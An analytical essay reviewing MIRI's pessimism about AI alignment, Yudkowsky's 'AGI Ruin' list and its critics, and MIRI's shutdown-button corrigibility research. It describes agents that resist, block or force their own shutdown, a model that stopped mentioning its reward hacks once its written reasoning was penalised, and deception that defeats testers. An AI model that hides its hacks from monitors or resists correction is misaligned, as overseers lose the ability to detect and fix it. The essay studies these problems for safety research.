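The post's April 1 date confused people, and Yudkowsky added to the confusion. In the last set of answers, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies that of course it is. He then advises the questioner to choose which world to live in by working out what is true.

In a forum comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed before he posted it, Bensinger clarified that the title and that last exchange were jokes. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more exaggeration than usual, though Yudkowsky did not mean "0%" literally. Bensinger explained that the title was funny because neither a low estimate of success nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy.

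MIRI had not announced a policy either. Bensinger confirmed that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would make decisions accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or required its researchers to share the pessimism or the framing. He added that researchers did not need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval to choose a research direction. Someone at MIRI who still believed in agent foundations could therefore keep working on it.

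He also denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below about 5%. His evidence was a survey from a year earlier in which five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question, as Bensinger (2021) reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, was how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The answers are therefore not probabilities of extinction. Extinction would count, but so might a good future that could have been far better, and one respondent complained about this ambiguity. Another, who answered 96%, said the figure might be more like 85% if it left out disasters caused by developers who did not care what happened.

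Bensinger sent the survey in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Seventeen recipients worked at MIRI. Five respondents named it as their affiliation, and others may have left that field blank. The five averaged 80%, compared with a mean of about 40% and a median of 30% for all respondents. Bensinger cautioned that the five might be more or less pessimistic than their colleagues.

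The five MIRI respondents also disagreed with one another. Subtracting their answers from 100% gives chances of avoiding the bad outcome that range from 2% to 34%. The highest and lowest odds differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.7 bits. Only two of the five were about as pessimistic as the post. The uncertainty about the starting point that causes the trouble in the worked example therefore existed within MIRI.

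Some of the pessimism was also old. Bensinger noted that in 2014, before Soares became executive director, the *Financial Times* paraphrased him as saying there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate of humanity's chances later rose above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where the cooperative spirit and understanding of the problem among some key people impressed him. It fell again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

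In this account, both changes came from Soares's view of politics and people. He was already at 5% when MIRI was just starting to publish its agenda, so the theory MIRI produced in between can't be the main reason for his low estimate in 2022, though disappointing research may have contributed. Bensinger guessed that both Soares and Yudkowsky had gradually become gloomier and less sure which actions would help. Yudkowsky started from a higher estimate, since he remembered odds of around 50%, but he did not say when he had held that view or what had changed it.

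### Did the framing help anyone?

Many comments were about morale. In one popular reply, a reader called the goal emotionally "tantamount to giving up," whatever the best course of action might be. The reader expected it to push people toward "ineffective doomerism" and planned to think carefully about the next move and get to work. Another commenter said the post had brought them to tears and suggested that better mental health support would make alignment researchers more productive.

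Bensinger answered that the two attitudes protect against opposite failures, Yudkowsky's against losing sight of reality and the critic's against losing the will to work. He told readers to try both and keep whichever worked for them, and said he would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone. This advice is sensible but more modest than Yudkowsky's post, in which he offered the framing to the whole community of people who shared his pessimism.

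Others kept the goal but tried to replace the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but he objected to the slogan. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which he did not find inspiring.

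Ladish preferred a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, and does better to work out which unlikely draws could still win and play so as to be ready for one of them. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more useful attitude. He also argued, as Yudkowsky had not spelled out, that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

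The main objection to "playing to your outs" was that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AGI, whereas card players know what is in the deck. Someone who can think of only one way may gamble recklessly on it, without noticing that they are assuming nobody else will find a better one. A second critic expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would get in one another's way.

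Ladish agreed that finding outs is hard, but thought the shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than the supply of dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. One critic replied that causing great damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few people convinced that they needed a dangerous plan might be enough to cause it. Ladish considered this a legitimate concern, but thought it mattered somewhat less because people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

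One commenter defended "dignity" as the more sensitive guide, because a person may still be able to sense which of two plans is more dignified when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%. The commenter acknowledged that this argument depends on whether people can sense the difference. They may not be able to, since dignity in the ordinary sense includes composure and a refusal to beg, which may have nothing to do with survival. Ladish's slogan has no better evidence behind it. Neither side tested its slogan on anyone, and Ladish was very confident only that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for Ladish himself.

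### Candour and its costs

Readers who disliked the pessimism often valued Yudkowsky's openness. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, but that this had not particularly worked, so he might as well speak plainly. One reader who put the chance of success at about 30% upvoted the post anyway, reasoning that a group finds the truth faster when its members say what they believe. In an exchange with a confused reader, Bensinger argued that high and low estimates of doom are both claims about the world, and that people should not have to meet a higher standard before voicing the high ones.

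Some commenters discussed Yudkowsky's effect on outsiders. One had a brother who dismissed the danger from AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cultish air. The commenter feared that posts like this would put off more people, including powerful ones. Another replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have taken the problem seriously.

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced his conclusion without giving the model behind it. This was largely fair for the April post, in which he stated the premise of near-certain failure with very little argument. He did not publish his technical reasons until June.

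LessWrong users later ranked "Death With Dignity" second among the 168 posts in the final round of voting on the best posts of 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Yudkowsky's June list came first, and Christiano's partly critical response to that list came third. Voters rated how good or important each post was, so the result doesn't measure how many of them thought humanity was doomed.

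A few people reported that the post had moved them to act. One, who had also read another group's alignment proposal and found it unworkable, concluded that nobody knew what to do and set aside four days to see whether there was any chance of contributing. A second described a fairly radical change of direction in life, and a third had decided not to leave the problem to the experts. These reports show that the framing did not demotivate everybody, but not which effect was more common, because people who give up on a subject seldom return to its forum to say so.

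### What was MIRI doing now?

The jokes hurt MIRI itself. One reader told Bensinger that, after the leaders' bleak remarks of the previous months, the ambiguous post had made it seem plausible that MIRI had no coherent strategy. The reader also said that some people felt "hung out to dry". Yudkowsky appeared to think that nearly every approach to alignment, including MIRI's, would fail, and he had not said what researchers elsewhere should do about it.

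Bensinger replied that a high estimate of the probability of doom is not a sign of an incoherent strategy. He recommended new approaches to alignment, especially ones that would make AI systems easier to understand, and building teams that could run first-rate experiments if a promising idea turned up. He conceded that MIRI was overdue for a post setting out its strategy in one place. In its January 2024 update, MIRI found a "glimmer of hope" in the growing public concern about AI since the release of ChatGPT, and explained that it had turned to policy work.

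About three years after "Death With Dignity", a critic in another forum discussion argued that MIRI should have accompanied its change of course with an open review of what had gone wrong in its past thinking. One participant had some sympathy but thought the demand suited MIRI less well than a neighbouring organisation that trained people in rationality, because MIRI had taken on a great scientific problem with a deadline that others controlled and so had less control over the outcome. That is a better reason to expect a review to be difficult, and perhaps to identify no culprit, than to avoid holding one. Soares had left open why the 2017 programme failed, and Yudkowsky's post did not help explain it.

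## What does the list of lethalities argue, and where do critics say it fails?

In June 2022, two months after "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky published the technical reasons for his pessimism in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". It has 43 numbered points. In points 1 to 9 he argues that humanity cannot avoid having to solve alignment, in points 10 to 36 that machine learning makes it extremely hard, and in points 37 to 43 that the people working on it are not up to the task.

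Yudkowsky published a list because he had tried several times to write something better organised and failed. He explained that readers have different reasons for thinking AGI would be survivable, and each wants their own reason answered first. He called the result a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and said publishing it seemed marginally more dignified than publishing nothing. Many points overlap or depend on one another in ways he doesn't state, so a critic who refutes one can't easily tell how much this weakens the conclusion. One reader found the original so long and disorderly that they wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which regroups the points under new headings.

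Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that performed one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require proofs or perfect agreement with human values. He also thought alignment was possible in principle. He said people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice.

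Yudkowsky's example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which transmits training signals badly through many layers. ReLU, the function max(*x*, 0), is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. He expected humanity to attempt alignment with similarly inferior methods.

Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them without much argument. In August, Krakovna (2022) published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of that team rated every point, speaking for themselves and not for the company. In a December 2023 review, Kosoy mainly criticizes Christiano's reply and defends part of the pessimism.

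The table groups Yudkowsky's points under the premises of one argument, then lists the points that fall outside it. The last three columns give the points on which Krakovna found the most agreement, division and disagreement among the eight raters.

| Premise or topic | Points | Agreement | Division | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI can become far more capable than people | 1–2 | 1, 2 | – | – |
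| Alignment must work on the first critical try | 3 | – | – | – |
| There is a time limit, which weak AI cannot remove | 4–9 | 8 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |
| Training in safe conditions must carry over to dangerous ones | 10–15 | 14 | 13, 15 | – |
| Optimising for an outcome does not install that goal | 16–20 | 16, 18 | 17 | – |
| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | 21–22 | – | 21, 22 | – |
| Inspection will not suffice | 25–33 | 28 | 30, 32, 33 | – |
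| Corrigibility and its alternative | 23–24 | 23 | – | 24 |
| Other unworkable schemes | 34–36 | 36 | 35 | – |
| The people working on the problem | 37–43 | – | 38, 41, 43 | 39, 42 |

The ratings understate how much the team disagreed with Yudkowsky. Krakovna noted that raters often accepted a point as he stated it but doubted that it made the danger as severe as he thought, and a single score could not record both judgments.

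### How suddenly AI could overtake people

Yudkowsky began with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He saw no reason for AGI to stop at the human level either. He argued that a system far above that level could overpower humanity through almost any connection to the outside world, if its goals gave it a reason to.

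Christiano accepted nearly all of this. He expected AI to become "wildly superhuman" and saw very little chance of people keeping control if an extremely powerful unaligned system was already running. But he thought AI would gradually get better at improving AI, much as human researchers do. He expected weaker systems to speed up research of all kinds, including alignment, long before any system could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps, which would leave much less time to use such help.

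Kosoy showed how a jump could follow from Christiano's own account of AI progress. Christiano had earlier modelled progress with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is the AI's capability and more capable AI improves faster. The solution is a hyperbola, a smooth curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Christiano had also argued that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it later, so the best available technology never jumps. Kosoy combined the two ideas, with the old technology's hyperbola representing AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and the new one's representing AI designed to improve itself.

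Suppose the old curve is 1/(20 − *t*), with *t* in years, and the new one is 1/(5(12 − *t*)). The new curve starts at a third the height of the old one. They meet at 0.1 in year 10, so capability does not jump, but its growth rate jumps from 0.01 to 0.05 a year. The date at which the curve reaches infinity moves from year 20 to year 12. Someone who studied the trend in year 9 would have expected that date to be eleven years away, when it was actually three years away.

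The example shows that smooth progress so far does not guarantee a long warning, but it is not evidence that a second curve exists. Kosoy thought one did because her theoretical work suggested that present AI lacked several key ingredients of human thought. For the same reason, she expected AGI to arrive later than Yudkowsky or Christiano did.

Progress up to 2026 has looked more like Christiano's picture. *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026*, a point-by-point review posted that April by the LessWrong user lc, argued that the sharp gain Yudkowsky predicted had not arrived, even though AI companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated parts of the work. But a commenter on lc's review who had just spoken to Christiano reported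 that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Both camps agree that a sharp gain could still come later.

### One critical try and a deadline

Most new technologies become safe because engineers watch them fail and fix them. Yudkowsky's third point is that this method stops working with the first system able to kill everyone, and he thought most of the danger came from this.

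Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures, standards of interpretability they couldn't yet meet and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer. Christiano's concern was that nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds AGI. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder, and the scientific problem less so.

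The accusation is not quite fair to the list, since Yudkowsky wrote in point 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, though he doubted it would still hold for stronger ones. Kosoy added, as another reason for doubt, that an experiment is most useful when a theory can interpret the result and extend it to new cases, and she thought alignment badly lacked such a theory.

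The time limit comes from competition. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He argued that holding back by all the powerful developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. A weak, safe AI would not help, because it could not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He therefore thought someone had to use an aligned AGI to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents others from building an unaligned AGI. As an example of the power required, he gave destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, but he did not recommend it.

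The claim that a few people must end the period of danger with one dramatic move is the weakest part of the argument. The DeepMind raters disagreed with it more than with almost anything else, though they accepted that the period has to end. Christiano thought aligned AI could reduce the risk in many smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit. He also pointed out that a company able to impose such a move by force could impose anything else, and that governments would treat the company as a threat to their existence.

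Kosoy also disliked the term "pivotal act". She preferred "AI defense system", which leaves open who runs it and how it works. Her version keeps the technical part of the premise, because any such defense would need an aligned AI capable enough to be useful. MIRI later changed "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" in point 6 of the version of the list on its website.

If governments could hold back AI for decades, the time limit would largely disappear. Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, and the raters were divided on this claim. Some thought cooperation among Western laboratories might provide enough time, or that extreme circumstances could make extreme agreements possible.

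### From safe training to dangerous use

Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to do serious harm, because they can't let it try to kill people and then penalize it. They have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations that never came up in training. Yudkowsky thought the move from low to high intelligence would change a system's situation drastically, because it gives the system new options in the world and new ways of thinking.

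Some problems may not appear until late. Yudkowsky's example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive the people training it. He reasoned that if nobody knows when this problem will first appear relative to the others, the natural guess is somewhere in the middle, so about half of the problems would appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weak systems, but they would first have to foresee all the dangerous ones.

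Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance, and that Yudkowsky's argument about the order doesn't change the chance of success. He reasoned that failing to solve deception would kill them regardless of what came next, while solving it would let them observe the remaining problems and work on those. His reply assumes that a solution found in a weak system keeps working in a strong one, which Yudkowsky doubts.

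He also denied that any foreseeable way of building AI involves a drastic leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. One DeepMind rater similarly asked why anybody would rely on desired behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train for it there too. In 2026, lc argued that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers have methods that still work from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then at the next step.

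A commenter on lc's review used the function max(*x*, 0) to explain why small steps might not be enough. Suppose capability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, while danger is zero until capability becomes positive and equals capability after that. For the first 50 months, every test shows that the system is harmless. Danger then begins to rise, although capability is growing no faster than before. In the commenter's example, the first model that can fool its testers is only slightly better than the one before it.

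Gradual training therefore helps if developers get a warning while they can still act on it. Christiano expected such warnings, partly because companies train their systems to do impressive things, so a system that hid its abilities would do worse in training than one that showed them. Kosoy objected that this depends on what the training covers, since a system trained where data are plentiful could fail on purpose when used where they are scarce.

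### Goals that training did not choose

Yudkowsky thought that even training that covered every situation would not reliably produce a system that wants what its developers rewarded. Evolution selected humans for leaving many descendants, but people came to want other things, and contraception let them pursue those things without having children. He treated human evolution as the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. He argued that developers who train a neural network face the same difficulty, because they can reward behaviour they see but do not know how to give the network a goal they have chosen.

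When people give the reward, a sufficiently capable system can also earn more of it by deceiving them or by taking control of how it is given. Yudkowsky knew of no method that reliably directs a system towards things in the world rather than its own inputs. In the 2026 debate, lc first dismissed this argument as similar to saying that language models merely predict the next word. After commenters objected, lc withdrew that part of the review, conceding that it attacked a straw man, but still found the argument weak.

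Christiano agreed that rewarding an AI for something does not generally make the AI want it. But he thought Yudkowsky inferred too much from evolution, which was undirected, whereas developers can shape training deliberately. He considered animal breeding a closer analogy. He expected that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would work across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans then took over the breeding, he thought it might not fail until humans were far more capable than they are now.

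Kosoy replied that breeders would have an easier job, since friendly people already exist and need only be selected, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. The people being bred might also learn to game the breeders' test, and developers without a theory of how training works have poor tools for shaping it. These are good reasons not to find the breeding analogy reassuring, but they do less to defend the evolutionary one, because Christiano was arguing only for a much more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

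Yudkowsky's next premise is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He argued that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but that it won't correct a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case and terrible behaviour elsewhere. He added that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved on the savannah could take people to the Moon, and that alignment has no such core.

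The raters were divided on both claims. One thought that a goal such as "help this agent" might be simple enough to serve as a core. Another was encouraged that people manage to extend their alignment to new circumstances. Christiano called Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalisation too sloppy to support several steps of inference, and said that researchers mostly did not know the answers yet. Kosoy agreed that they did not know, but thought this counted against the optimists, whose methods might fail in practice for unforeseen reasons.

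Experience since then has not settled how far an AI's abilities carry over from one task to another. In point 8 Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc replied that AI companies spend billions of dollars training for particular skills, and that those skills improve much faster than others. If skills can develop separately like this, somebody might build an AI that is excellent at alignment research but poor at seizing power. Another participant answered that models trained to write software also get better at legal work, and that each generation improves in every area. The participants agreed that figures from inside the companies would help to resolve the dispute, but nobody had any.

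### Checking a system from the outside and the inside

Developers could try to catch a bad goal by reading a system's internal workings or by checking its plans before anyone carries them out. Yudkowsky wrote in point 25 that nobody knew what was going on inside large neural networks. He thought better tools would not be enough, because learning that one system is planning to kill people would not show developers how to build a powerful system that isn't. Several raters accepted this but thought he had overlooked how much such a discovery would change the behaviour of companies and governments.

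Yudkowsky also argued that people checking a plan they could not have devised would be unable to work out all its effects, because it must use facts they don't know. Christiano considered this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, arguing that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Kosoy called Christiano's point true and relevant and said that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge it, though she saw major challenges in making the checks foolproof.

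She was more sceptical about Christiano's hope of splitting a large task into small pieces that people can check separately. This works for formal proofs, where each step is valid or invalid by itself. But following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking about the subject, and she argued that nobody can learn it from one small piece. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 fit both views. They show how far checking can go when every step is formal, but a plan for making the world safe from AI would not consist of formal steps.

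### Google's accidental experiment

Point 27 is easier to test than most. Yudkowsky wrote that when developers train a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they select partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well through an unintended shortcut.

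*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

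*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence about hacks.

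If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, then by a rough calculation the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the vocabulary would then have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse.

Yudkowsky's supporters can cite this as the effect he described. Pressure on the visible signs of bad behaviour in a present-day model unintentionally removed signs but not the behaviour itself. They can add that a developer who never trains against a detector may still produce the effect by discarding every model that sets it off and keeping the first one that doesn't.

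Christiano's side can cite the same result as an example of learning before the critical try. Google noticed the failure in a small run, measured it against a comparison and has a simple remedy: read the reasoning without penalising it. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. In 2022, one DeepMind rater was unsure how much the effect mattered in practice, and the team listed measuring it in more capable systems as possible future work. The result partly answers that question, but it involved written reasoning, and a model that stops mentioning its hacks has not necessarily formed a plan to hide them.

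### Are the arguments strong enough for the confidence?

Christiano's broadest complaint was that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but drew conclusions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He thought Yudkowsky treated the failure of one version of an idea as a reason to give up on the whole idea. Showing that a line of research will fail requires considering every way future researchers might carry it out, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

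Christiano also did not accept that Yudkowsky had earned trust through past predictions. Yudkowsky had bet against the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists found in 2012, and had expected AGI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were as well supported as he believed, he should be able to state more accurate predictions than other people, and offered to compete with him. Kosoy was sympathetic and called the Higgs prediction "incredibly biased", but she also found many of the optimists overconfident.

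The argument over track records continued in 2026, when lc wrote that people around Yudkowsky had predicted the course of AI quite precisely while disagreeing with him. One commenter objected that this was true of hardly anyone but Christiano, who had made mistakes too. Another replied that several people had shared Christiano's expectations, and that they themselves would have predicted badly if they had deferred to MIRI's writings.

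Kosoy thought Christiano had missed an important argument of Yudkowsky's, that the less people know about AI, the more they should worry. If the designers of a rocket have overlooked something, the mistake is much more likely to blow it up than to make it use less fuel. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of AI, because only a narrow range of futures would be good.

Christiano believed that hopes can be "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several would be enough. Suppose five independent things each have a 50% chance of going well. The chance of survival is about 3% if all five must go well, and about 97% if one is enough. Kosoy's rocket resembles the first case. Christiano's view of alignment is closer to the second, since he thought a lot of the chance of survival lay in worlds where the problem turns out to be fairly easy.

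The real situation probably mixes the two. Several research approaches might each produce an aligned system, but every developer able to cause a catastrophe would have to adopt whichever one succeeds, or that approach would have to help restrain the developers who don't. Neither Yudkowsky's list nor Christiano's reply contains a calculation that combines these, and Yudkowsky's premises as stated do not imply a probability close to zero.

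The arguments still support a good deal of worry. Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome, but that the existing arguments made it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. That is a fair estimate of what the list establishes, though Yudkowsky's own conclusion was far more pessimistic.

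### Which points concern MIRI's own record

Yudkowsky hardly appealed to MIRI's experience in the technical part. The exception is point 23, where he argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning and mentioned that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down. He also wrote, in points 7 and 11, that people had looked for a pivotal act weak enough to be safe and had not found one, but this was a search for a strategy. The other 33 of the first 36 points do not depend on MIRI's experience. The DeepMind raters could endorse several of them without having an opinion of MIRI's work, and Krakovna's summary of point 23 omits the failed attempt.

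The list's last seven points contain its judgments of people. Yudkowsky wrote in point 38 that the field of AI safety was "not making real progress" and could not recognise progress if it happened. His reason, as in the September 2021 chat, was that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. In points 39 to 41 he said that he did not know how to teach others to notice fatal difficulties for themselves, and he took the lack of any other such list as a sign that few people could write one. He ended by complaining that humanity had no plan.

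None of these points was among those the raters agreed with most, and two were among those they rejected most firmly. One rater agreed with some of the arguments on the list and wrote that they had often made those arguments themselves. Christiano mentioned a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he led, that discussed at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of them overlapped with Yudkowsky's. But Christiano also thought that many safety projects made no progress on the key difficulties, and that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most relevant problems. Point 38 is therefore an extreme form of a criticism that Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's main opponents, shared.

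Yudkowsky's criticism of people who pick manageable problems is a poor description of agent foundations, since in April he had defended MIRI for attempting the real problem. He did not name agent foundations or logical induction in the list, or say whether such theory was worth having.

Several of the technical points could serve as arguments for theoretical research. Yudkowsky limited points 10, 17 and 19 mostly to the current way of building AI, and the textbook he imagined consists of simple, robust ideas that nobody has found yet. In points 34 and 35 he reasoned about what superintelligent systems could agree on by examining one another's code, which is a question in decision theory. Kosoy, who shared many of his premises, concluded that the world should stop advancing AI and do more theory. She was less pessimistic than he was, partly because she had hopes for her own theoretical research.

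MIRI's experience may still have affected how confident its leaders were. Soares has said he thinks alignment is fairly difficult mainly because of his experience working on it, and Christiano suspected that the same was true of Yudkowsky. Christiano did not think the experience justified so much confidence, because society had put very little total effort into the problem and he thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress even on most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

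## What did MIRI fail to find about shutdown, and what does the failure show?

In point 23 of his list, which is also on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky mentions MIRI's failed search for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. Part of this work is public, unlike the 2017 programme, so outsiders can check what MIRI tried and where it failed.

The main idea came from Armstrong (2010), *Utility indifference*, which imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of trouble. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off. He later wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it as "a new problem area", and it appeared at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January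 2015.

### What the agent has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score. For almost any goal, such an agent expects to achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Soares and his colleagues studied a shutdown button as a small model of a larger problem, which is that an agent with a mistaken goal will by default protect that goal from correction. They did not expect anyone to fit a literal button to a real AGI.

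They assumed that the programmers had written two utility functions. *U*<sub>N</sub> covers normal work and may contain errors, and *U*<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. The task was to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
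4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The researchers rejected some easier fixes, such as penalising deception, because the agent would still look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also did not think it would be enough to make the agent unsure of its goal. An agent that had to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but was unsure what satisfies them, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

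### A toy case

Suppose continued work is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 1. Someone will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and blocking the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average. Blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it.

The programmers can raise the payoff for shutdown. The table also includes the option of forcing a press, again at a cost of 1.

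| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Force a press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9 | 0 | Block it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | Force a press |

If an agent wants to be shut down but can't reach the shutdown button, it may do something terrible to make its programmers press it.

With these numbers, there is some room for error, since the agent leaves the button alone for any shutdown payoff between 8 and 12. If interfering reduces the agent's payoff by *k* instead of 1, the range runs from 10 − 2*k* to 10 + 2*k*, so an agent that loses only 0.1 by interfering leaves the button alone only between 9.8 and 10.2. More capable agents will presumably find ways to interfere that lose them less, and the two payoffs then have to match almost exactly and keep matching. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that wins the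 lottery, now expects much more from continuing, and so has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

Utility indifference keeps the payoffs equal by recalculating one of them. After a press, the agent receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction term that depends on its earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

E is the expected value, given what follows the bar. The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second subtracts the payoff it expected from shutting down. In the toy case *f* is 10 − 1 = 9, which brings the shutdown payoff to 10. If a lottery win makes continued work worth 1,000, *f* rises to 999 and the payoffs match again. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because its earlier action has already fixed *f* and it can now maximise only *U*<sub>S</sub>.

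### Where indifference breaks down

Now suppose the button will decay unless the agent spends 0.1 on maintenance. The agent ends up with 9.9 if it maintains the button and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the button decay.

Harsher punishment in *U*<sub>S</sub> does not help. If *U*<sub>S</sub> gives −1,000 when someone presses the button and the machine keeps running, the correction for an agent that neglects the button becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. This cancels the whole punishment, so the agent's total after a press is still 10. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent will accept any loss in *U*<sub>S</sub>, however large, for any gain in *U*<sub>N</sub>, however small. An agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would not make even a slight effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017)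 adds that an agent with a cruder form of indifference might gain a little by taking the button apart and using its resources for something else.

Indifference also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case except the best.

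They thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the problem with the coin. The neglected button looked harder to them, because two of their requirements conflict. If "otherwise maximise *U*<sub>N</sub>" means behaving exactly as a *U*<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would until someone presses the button, the agent has to save the 0.1, and no choice of formula can change that. If the programmers want the agent to maintain the button, they have to decide how much it should give up to do so. They can't sensibly answer "at all costs", since the agent might then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. So MIRI lacked, among other things, a clear statement of what it wanted the agent to do.

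### What Yudkowsky and Christiano made of it

In 2015, Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of the two functions would work. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, and they called the problem wide open.

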